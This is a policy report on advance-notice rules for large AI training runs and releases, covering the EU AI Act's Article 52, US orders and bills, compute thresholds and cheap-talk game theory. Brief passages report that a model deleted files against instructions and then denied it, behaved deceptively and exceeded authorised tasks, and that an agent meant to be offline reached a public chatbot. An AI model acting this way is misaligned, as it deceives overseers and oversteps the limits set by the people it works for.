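# Advance notice of large AI training runs and model releases: whether announcements bind and how rules can make them costly

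## What an advance notice says and what it does not promise

Advance notice, in AI regulation, is a developer's statement that it plans to train or release a very large AI model. The developer may address it to an authority, to rivals or to the public. Some governments now require or invite such notice. The main duty under the European Union's AI Act is that a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service. In the United States, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which developers may give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary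 system for early government access* (2026). Companies also announce runs and release dates unprompted, in blog posts and on product pages.

Each of these statements describes a plan that the company may drop, postpone, or never have meant to carry out. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart for a long time.

### How a large model comes about

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that adjusts the weights, example by example, until the model produces useful output. The size of a run, called its training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A compute threshold is a size above which a rule applies.

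Erben and colleagues estimate that developers start planning a large run three to twelve months before it begins. They work out how many chips they can get, choose a design for the model, and collect and clean the data. They then run scaling experiments, small trial runs that engineers use to project how the full-size model will behave and how efficiently the chips will work. They usually commit chips to the run only in the last two weeks or so before the start.

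By that time people inside the company can say roughly how large the run will be, because compute is a product of four quantities:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 per cent of that speed, performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It passes 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Before the run starts, the company knows the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation fairly well, but it can still change how long the run lasts. If it stops on day 20, it has used about 7 × 10^24 operations, and its advance notice that the run would pass 10^25 turns out to be wrong even though the company filed it honestly.

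The first and usually the largest stage of training is pre-training. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises others. They alternate this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, filters and web access. Some models are used only inside the company. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, for which EU law uses the term "placing on the market". A developer can release the weights for anyone to download,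 which it cannot undo, or keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet.

Real projects are less orderly than this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, and Erben and colleagues expect that some companies may move to continuous training, where compute accumulates over long periods with no clear start or end. A notice about pre-training alone would then cover a shrinking part of the work. Companies also use some finished models internally without releasing them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know particularly little about these systems.

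### Who wants notice, and what for

A regulator mostly wants advance notice so that it has time to prepare. In an example from Erben and colleagues, a regulator that needs four weeks to set up test equipment and assign experts must hear from the developer at least four weeks before the model is finished. Earlier notice would give it more time but worse information, because the developer is still guessing during the planning months. If the developer gives notice when it commits its chips, the regulator also gets figures it can later compare with cloud providers' records or energy use.

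European and American officials would use notice of a release differently. Under Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, notification is partly meant to help the AI Office, the Commission's body for large AI models, anticipate what is coming to market. This is especially important for open-source models, because the Act may be harder to enforce once anyone can download a model. American officials would use the time for testing. Under the June 2026 order, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), national security agencies lead a classified review to decide which models count as "covered", and the government may extend early access to "trusted partners" of its choosing.

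From the planned start date and number of operations in the same notices, rival developers can estimate when a competitor's next model will arrive and hurry their own. A release date may lead them to move a launch or cut a price. Some rivals, though, say they would like to slow down. Senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed a 2026 statement on pacing AI research. Its central point, according to The Decoder's *frontier ai developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating do not yet exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. A company willing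 to slow down if others do has to know what the others are about to start, so advance notice is more useful to it than any report after the fact.

Foreign governments share that interest and have fewer ways of looking inside. They would care most about large pre-training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a limit on such runs as imprecise, since danger can also come from post-training or from smaller, more efficient runs, but suggests it might work even between states that trust each other little. A government could compare another state's notices with what it can observe of the known data centres.

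The public has little use for news of a scaling experiment but can act on notice of a release. With a month's warning, volunteers who maintain widely used software could fix security holes before a model that is good at finding them reaches everyone. Customers use the notice to decide whether to buy now or wait, and investors use it to value the company's prospects, which gives the company a reason to announce more than it has.

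### Informing, waiting and binding

Suppose a developer writes to an authority, "We will start a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations on 1 March." The effect of this notice depends on the rule under which the developer sends it.

If a rule only requires a developer to provide information, the developer may start on 1 March, in June or never. The authority learns something about the developer's intentions but has no power over them. The European notification works this way, since the company must give the Commission information but can continue training in the meantime.

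A waiting period that forbids a developer to start until 30 days after filing gives officials time to ask questions and, under a stricter rule, to object. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual tightening in which companies would first tell the government about planned runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and in time perhaps need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The 30 days in the American order resemble a waiting period, except that no developer has to take part. Even a compulsory waiting period only prevents a developer from starting too soon and does not require it to start at all.

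An announcement binds the sender, and so becomes a commitment, only if a rule or contract attaches a loss to breaking it. With a deposit, for example, the developer pays money on filing, gets it back if it carries out the plan, and loses it if it cancels the plan or postpones it indefinitely. A nonrefundable fee makes filing more expensive but leaves the developer just as free to drop or postpone the plan afterwards. Without some such cost, and without any way to check the statement when the developer makes it, a notice is what economists call cheap talk. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act or statement that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating.

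A promise to pause, or to stay below a certain size, restrains a developer from doing something risky, but a promise to release a model on a given day encourages risk. A company that would lose a deposit by missing the date has a reason to release a model that its own testers distrust. Officials concerned with safety should much prefer the first kind of promise.

### Five ways notice and conduct come apart

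The companies in the following examples are invented, except where a name appears.

A start-up notifies a regulator in March that it will begin a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations in June. It has no chips and no contract for any, but it wants investors to hear of the filing, and they do. The run never begins. This was an empty notice, one that the sender had no serious intention of acting on. If the start-up had instead reserved chips, but the supplier delivered them late and the money had run out by then, the notice would not have been empty, yet the regulator's file would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would do best to see the start-up's contracts and records of its experiments when it files.

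A large run can also begin without any notice. A developer could split the work across chips rented from three cloud companies so that none of them sees a large run, an evasion that Erben and colleagues consider possible for a sufficiently motivated company. An honest developer may also cross the European threshold without giving notice. It might pre-train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, and then add 3 × 10^24 operations of post-training in small batches. Nobody at the company would have started anything they considered a large run, but if regulators count everything that changes the weights, as Erben and colleagues broadly recommend, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

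Announced dates can slip. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its next run will start on 1 September, at the end of August moves the start to November, and in late October moves it to February. Each date was true when the developer gave it, but the regulator relied on out-of-date notices between announcements and has now booked testers three times. Anthropic disclosed a delay in November 2026 (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and safeguards, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027*, and Amodei said that it might wait longer. An outsider can infer very little about a developer's good faith from one postponement with a stated reason, but a run that is repeatedly postponed is more suspicious.

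A pause is harder to confirm than a run. Suppose a developer announces a 90-day halt to all pre-training, but its data centre draws as much power as before because, the company explains, the same chips are now serving customers. Its rivals must decide whether to match a halt that they cannot confirm. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and some other work with its most powerful models after an agent that should have been offline reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company may well have done what it described, but outsiders had only its word for it. Verification means a check by someone other than the developer that a notice matches what happened. For a pause, an inspector must establish that none of the company's chips is doing the forbidden work. The task is larger between states, because there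 may also be chips that the inspector does not know about.

In the remaining case, a developer promises customers a new model on 10 October. On 2 October its testers discover that the model deletes files against instructions and then denies it, and the company cancels the release. Something close to this happened at OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised.

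A safety regulator should welcome a company's decision to withdraw a planned release because of its own test results. Withdrawal alone therefore does not prove bad faith, and a regulator that fined every company for withdrawing would have fined OpenAI for acting on its test results. The next company would learn to release its model anyway or to avoid naming a date.

Safety is also the most respectable reason a company can give for a cancellation, so a developer whose model is merely late or disappointing may be tempted to cite it. Sometimes the company gives no reason. In 2024 Anthropic's website described a model called Claude 3.5 Opus as coming "later this year", and then the phrase disappeared. That December, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, summarized competing accounts that readers could not have chosen between from the website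 alone. Bloomberg had reported that large training runs at the leading companies were producing disappointing results and that this model's timetable was slipping. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company was using it to improve a smaller one.

Three questions follow for anyone who designs or relies on a notice rule. Can a developer satisfy the rule with empty notices, at little or no cost? How can a rule make empty notices costly without punishing a developer that stops for safety? And what has happened in the past when people had to rely on advance notices? The European duty has applied only since August 2025 and the American order dates from June 2026, so most of the experience comes from older systems, including takeover bids, satellite filings and warnings of missile launches.

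## What AI notice rules require, in force and proposed

Among the European and American rules in force in December 2026, only Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to tell an authority about a very large model before training ends. In the United States, early notice to the federal government is voluntary, and state laws mostly let a developer report on the day of release. Members of Congress have introduced stricter bills, and in 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule on planned training runs but never finalized it. These rules and proposals differ in what triggers a notice, how early it is due, who receives it, what the developer must show and what the penalty is. None explicitly covers a developer that gives notice and then drops its plan.

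### The European notification

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches "high-impact capabilities", or after it becomes known that it will. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the capability condition.

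A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through the economy or society. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if its provider did not notify the Commission. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

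The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change Article 52. It did change other provisions, including the list of prohibited practices and the rule on training staff to use AI. The Commission's edition of the Act labels the passages that the regulation added or amended, and Article 52 has no such label.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, are not legally binding, but they reflect the Commission's interpretation of the duty and will guide its enforcement. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the company must track its compute during and after training, and notify the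 Commission if the total is on course to exceed the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the company calculated it.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), companies must count the compute they spend on generating artificial training data, even data they later discard, towards the notification threshold of 10^25 operations. They can leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models. Estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company can make an acceptable estimate below the threshold and still cross it. For example, if it estimates 8 × 10^24 operations and the true figure is 30 per cent higher, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out.

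The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that helps companies show compliance, adds a longer-range forecast. Developers that sign its safety chapter estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. Most of the relevant providers have signed. The forecast is about a level of capability, so it need not mention any particular training run, and a developer that misses the date has not broken a promise.

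### When a developer knows

Article 52 does not define when it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues identify six points in a model's development at which the developer knows progressively more about the final figure.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Advantage of notice at this point | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, most compute available | Longest time to prepare | Very high uncertainty |
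| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough model size, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Early notice with basic specifications | Compute estimate still very uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Estimate rests on experimental data | Method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips, working training software | High confidence before the main expense | Little time for regulators to prepare |
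| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use | Direct measurement | Late for prevention |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | Exact figure | Too late for prevention |

They recommend the fourth point. By then the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. A regulator that wanted notices during infrastructure planning would have to accept many honest withdrawals, which would make an empty notice hard to spot.

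The fourth point also lets a regulator ask for evidence. Erben and colleagues list what a developer should have on hand:

- the number and type of chips for each training phase
- the efficiency it expects, based on its scaling experiments
- its method of estimating compute, with assumptions such as the size of the dataset and the rate of hardware failure
- the shortest and longest durations it has planned
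- a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date

They also mention testing the developer's understanding by having it predict, before training, how the full model will score on evaluations. A start-up with no chips and no experiments would struggle to assemble such a file. However, the list came from outside experts, and the Commission has not adopted it. The Commission's own guidelines require much less, mainly the estimate and a description of the method.

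Even at the fourth point, the legal deadline can fall after training has begun. If a developer commits its chips on 1 June and starts the run on 6 June, it has until 15 June to notify the Commission. By then, nine days into training, the cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would have performed about 3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would still have weeks or months before the model was complete, enough time to arrange tests, but it could not have discussed the run with the developer beforehand.

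A company that trains continuously may have no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that it give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. If several companies train a model in turn, notice should come when one of them is reasonably certain that the combined total will pass the threshold.

### A notified model that never appears

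Article 52 does not cover a company that notifies the Commission of a model and then abandons it. A provider can request reassessment only if the Commission itself designated the model, and no earlier than six months after the designation. The guidelines require a provider to notify again when the facts change substantially, but only if the Commission has accepted the provider's arguments against the classification. The Commission's list of documents for providers to send through its secure platform includes notifications, requests for reassessment, incident reports and safety reports, but no form for withdrawing a notification.

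The article does not require a company to tell the AI Office that it has cancelled a training run, so the Office may be left with an outdated notice, although staff who talk regularly with the developer would probably hear about the cancellation. The company might even argue that it never had to give notice. The duty applies to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the EU market, which it has not done if it abandons the model during training. The guidelines clearly call for notice before a model is placed on the market, but they do not bind the courts.

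Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. The fines can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover, and the Commission can also demand information or access to a model and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and intends to use the formal powers where those are not enough.

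These penalties give a cautious company good reason to notify early. Failing to notify could cost it 3 per cent of its turnover. A notice about a run that never happens costs little more than the paperwork, because most of the cost of the continuing duties that follow comes from testing and protecting a model.

### The American proposal of 2024

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a rule the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024, dealt with planned runs more directly than the European rule. It would have required American companies and individuals to report every quarter if they were carrying out, or planned to carry out within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations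 per second and fast connections between the machines.

Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. After receiving one, the department would send questions about planned and ongoing training, who held the model's weights, protection against theft, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The developer had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing, and seven days to answer any further questions.

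Fixed reporting dates give uneven warning. A developer that planned in early April to start a run on 1 October would have reported it on 15 April, five and a half months ahead. One that planned on 20 July to start on 10 October would not have had to report the run until 15 October, after it had begun. Most notices given several months ahead would also have come from the planning stage, when compute estimates are very uncertain, according to Erben and colleagues.

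The proposal had no clause on withdrawing a plan, but its quarterly reports would have revealed many changes. A developer that reported a run in April and cancelled it in June would have left it out of the July filing. If it had no other run or cluster to report, it would instead have filed a statement of no applicable activities each quarter until it had filed seven in a row. Officials would therefore have received almost two years of statements from anyone who announced a run. Lying in one of these statements would have been more serious than letting a plan lapse.

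Officials would still have learned little from these statements about why a company had changed its plans. A company that had completed its run and one that had never started would have filed the same statement of no activity, and the department would have had to ask to tell them apart. The proposed section also set no penalty of its own and no charge for changing plans.

The department never made the rule final. The rule rested partly on an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. None of the American measures since then has included quarterly statements about future runs.

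### Access before release

Federal policy now focuses on model releases. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers could ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The 30 days of voluntary government access are counted back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release.

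Trump's AI executive order sets 30 days as the maximum period of government access, so a developer that gives two days stays within the framework. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but did not describe its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports. The White House still had not published it on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam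 Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process productive. When a company does not disclose this, customers and rivals cannot tell whether it gave notice or, if it did, whether it later changed its mind.

It is also unclear how much the government can do with early access. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the state of the small Commerce Department centre that assesses the safety of new models. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The NSA has far greater resources, but its reviews under the order concentrate on cyber capabilities. (The White House accord of September 2026 is a separate set of voluntary controls and audits.)

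Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or Secure AI Act, would require providers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. Providers would also have to enter the model in a public registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before release. Warner introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S.5061 on 21 July 2026.

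A developer could not satisfy this rule by announcing a model that does not exist, because it has to hand over the model itself. However, officials would hear nothing until training had largely finished. Giving them access would not commit the developer to releasing the model. If it cancelled the release on day 15 because of its own test results, it would owe no fine. The NSA would have spent two weeks on a model that nobody outside the company was going to use, which is an acceptable loss for a safety regulator.

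Under the bill, penalties begin only when a provider releases a model without giving the required access. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the security guidance that follows testing. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the provider seven days to correct the violation. The provider can do this, even if its notice was late, by withdrawing the model from the market and giving the NSA access.

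According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would not require the provider to get approval before releasing its model or to fix problems that the tests revealed. The law firm also notes that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished testing after 21 days. The firm considered the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of this Congress.

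The fine would be small for the largest companies unless courts went well beyond the minimum. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is $600 million. Fines of $100,000 a day would take more than 16 years to reach that amount. A company racing a rival to market might decide that a week or two of fines was worth paying.

An older bill before the U.S. Senate, S.2938 of 2025, sets a higher penalty than Warner's bill, at least $1 million a day. It would ban anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they complied with its requirements on developers. The Department of Energy would run a programme of standardised and classified tests. Warner's bill would not ban a developer that skipped its required steps from releasing a model.

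### Reports on the day of release

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a developer to publish a report on each new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, before or at the same time as deploying it. The report would include the release date, the intended use, any restrictions, and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply by publishing on the morning of release, so officials and the public might get no advance notice.

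The bill does contain one requirement that applies before release. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Department of Commerce. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The statement, renewed every year, would name the company, its main owners and its contact people. It would not include any model, training run or date, so officials would learn who might train a frontier model but not when.

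Large developers would also pay a fee with the statement. The fee only has to cover the cost of administering the register, and it would not depend on how many runs a company announced or cancelled. The penalty for developing a model without a statement would be $10,000 a day. Violations of the bill's other reporting duties would carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and every further day would count as a new violation.

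Of these texts, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to forbidding an empty announcement. It would bar a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its report about any subject the report must cover, including the release date. A company that published a report with a date it did not intend to meet would therefore risk a penalty, while one that made a reasonable statement in good faith would not. The protection is narrow because the duty to report arises from deploying a model. A company that never deployed the model could argue that its document was not a report under the Act, and companies could avoid the risk by publishing only on release day. The provision does not cover statements in blog posts or to investors.

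California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new model. Legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York also has a frontier AI law, and a similar bill in Illinois was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

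Congress may override these laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, adopts many of their safety provisions and would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would also add a voluntary federal testing programme. If Congress passed it in that form, the United States would have one standard for reports at release, but developers would still choose whether to give early notice.

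### What a compute threshold misses

A company can estimate training compute before the model exists, and a compute threshold exempts small developers, who cannot afford runs that large. But regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that.

A company with better algorithms can build a stronger model with fewer operations. Under a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company that built a leading model with 9 × 10^25 would not have to give notice, while one that used 2 × 10^26 on a weaker model would.

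Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms let developers get more capability from less compute over time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell, for example, to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. In 2029 a developer could build an equally capable model with 3.7 × 10^24 operations, without having to notify even the European Commission. A regulator could respond by regularly lowering the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would only allow the department to raise it. The drafters were presumably worried about burdening companies whose models had become ordinary. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold in either direction.

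Erben and colleagues give further reasons why the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Some models now gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering a question, which training compute totals don't include. Developers also train models on data generated by other models, and update their models so often that it is hard to decide when an update counts as a new model.

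Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which operations a rule counts. Suppose a model uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for post-training and 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial data. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts the original training and later modifications, which total 9.5 × 10^25, and does not mention artificial data. The European method includes the artificial data, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The model would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only by the European count.

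Erben and colleagues would use thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would have a permanent expert body adjust the figure as the technology changes. They acknowledge that companies could exploit this by strategically disclosing capabilities they never deploy. Companies could also file notices of training runs they don't intend to carry out. If a regulator set the threshold to cover the 20 largest runs on record, five invented runs larger than the rest would push the five smallest real ones below it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count only runs it had confirmed or promptly remove abandoned plans, which no current rule obliges developers to report.

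A regulator could instead define its targets by capability, as the Secure AI Act does. The Act covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A board at NIST would develop the tests. Such a rule would cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. But developers cannot test a model before training it and can only forecast its abilities from smaller experiments. Capability is therefore a good trigger for notice of a release, but a compute estimate is still the most practical trigger for notice of a training run. A regulator that wanted both kinds of notice would probably need both triggers, and would have to keep lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

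### The rules side by side

| Text and status | Trigger | How early | To whom | What the developer shows | If the plan changes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52; in force | More than 10^25 operations, reached or foreseen | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | Compute estimate and method | No provision for an abandoned model | Up to 3% of global turnover |
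| Commerce Department rule; proposed 2024, never final | Run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster, planned within six months | Quarterly, up to six months ahead | Department of Commerce | Planned activities, then answers on security, weights and tests | Next quarterly filing omits the run; up to seven statements of no activity | None in the proposed section |
| Executive Order 14409; in force, voluntary | Model meets a classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal government | Access to the model | No provision | None |
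| Secure AI Act, S.5061; bill | Capabilities that pose a serious national risk | At least 21 days before release | NSA, with registration at NIST | Weights and the software to run them | No provision before release; withdrawal and access cure a violation | At least $100,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act; bill | Release of a model above 10^26 operations; for large developers, also developing one | Report by release; company statement before development | The public and the Department of Commerce | Risk assessments and release date; owners and contacts | No provision | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day without a statement |
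| California's frontier AI law; in force | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | By the time of release | The public | Report on the model and its risks | No provision | Up to $1 million per violation |

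## Theory: when an announcement is believed and what a cost adds

No rule in force or before Congress charges a developer for announcing a training run and then dropping it, so anyone who receives a notice has to decide how far to believe it. Economists have studied that decision since the early 1980s with simple mathematical games in which an informed sender sends a message and a receiver acts on it. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone. These games leave out most of what happens inside a company, but they show when a free message isn't credible and how large a charge would make it so.

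### How much a free message can convey

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that a message can be informative even if it costs nothing to send. If the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough, the mistakes a misinformed listener makes hurt the speaker too. In one of their examples, a company wants to give a new employee a demanding job if she is able and an easier one if she is not. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whether or not she is able, the company learns nothing by asking her.

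Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled the cases in between. The sender knows a number, the receiver wants to choose an action that matches it, and the sender would like the action to be somewhat higher. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the number lies, and that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later corrected a proof in the paper, but the theorem stands.)

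Suppose a developer knows how ready it is for its next large run, on a scale from 0 (nothing prepared) to 1 (about to start). A rival wants to plan around the true figure, while the developer wants it to plan around a figure that is higher by an amount b, in the hope that it will hold back. If every value is equally likely, the largest number of distinct messages that can carry meaning is

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

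*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) works this out for several values of b. The developer can send seven meaningful messages when b is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25, the formula gives one message, so the rival learns nothing. However, the language models that the paper then tested as senders revealed far more than the theory predicts.

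With b = 0.12, the two messages are "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The rival responds to each by planning for the middle of the range, 0.13 or 0.63. A developer at 0.20 wants the rival to plan for 0.32. Claiming to be in the upper range would make the rival plan for 0.63, which is 0.31 too high. Telling the truth makes it plan for 0.13, which is only 0.19 too low, so the developer tells the truth. If the developer could name an exact figure, it would add a little, the rival would learn to subtract a little, and the figure would no longer be informative. This is a reason to put more trust in "we plan a large run next year" than in an exact size and date, unless someone can check the details or punish a false announcement.

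### Two developers and one free notice

Most of the questions about advance notice come up in a simpler game. Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, can each start a large training run or wait, and the market has room for one new model. The first number in each cell is Alder's profit and the second is Birch's, in units of, say, $100 million.

| | Birch starts | Birch waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder starts** | −2, −2 | 6, 0 |
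| **Alder waits** | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each wants to be the only one to start, and each would rather wait than share the market. If they cannot communicate and neither has a claim to go first, the equilibrium that treats them alike is one in which each starts with some probability p. Starting must then be exactly as good as waiting:

6(1 − p) − 2p = 0, so p = 0.75.

Both start 56 per cent of the time and lose money, and neither starts 6 per cent of the time. On average each earns 0, the same as if it had not started.

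Now suppose Alder can publish a notice, free of charge, that it will start on 1 March. If Birch believes the notice, it waits, since 0 is better than −2. Alder then does best by starting, which earns it 6. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, because the speaker has a reason to carry out the plan once the listener believes it.

The notice is less useful if Birch publishes one as well. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms that talk before entering a market that can support only one of them. He found that talk sometimes helps them coordinate but cannot ensure that they do if their interests conflict even slightly. If one firm says it will enter and the other says it will stay out, they do as they said. If both say the same thing, each has to guess what the other will do, as it would have without talking.

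According to Rasmusen's commentary on this article, *Notes on Item 30* (2001), the result depends on the special assumption that a firm that stays out does better when its rival enters than when nobody does. Alder and Birch do not meet this assumption, because a firm that waits always gets 0. Neither loses anything by announcing a start, so both always announce one and the notices have no effect.

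Suppose instead that a developer that waits gains 1 when its rival trains, perhaps because it can study the finished model. Without messages, each now starts with probability 2/3 and earns 0.67 on average. If they publish notices at the same time, each announces a start with probability 16/17. In about 11 per cent of cases only one announces a start, and that developer trains while the other waits. Otherwise each again starts with probability 2/3. The chance that exactly one developer trains rises from 44 to 51 per cent, and each earns 0.98 on average. If they could agree to take turns, each would average 3.5. Free announcements by both sides therefore help a little, but a rule that lets one developer speak first would help them more.

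### Aumann's test

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected that listeners may have no reason to believe even a self-committing message. His test is whether the sender would want the listener to believe the message even if the sender planned to do something else. If so, sincere and insincere senders will send the same message.

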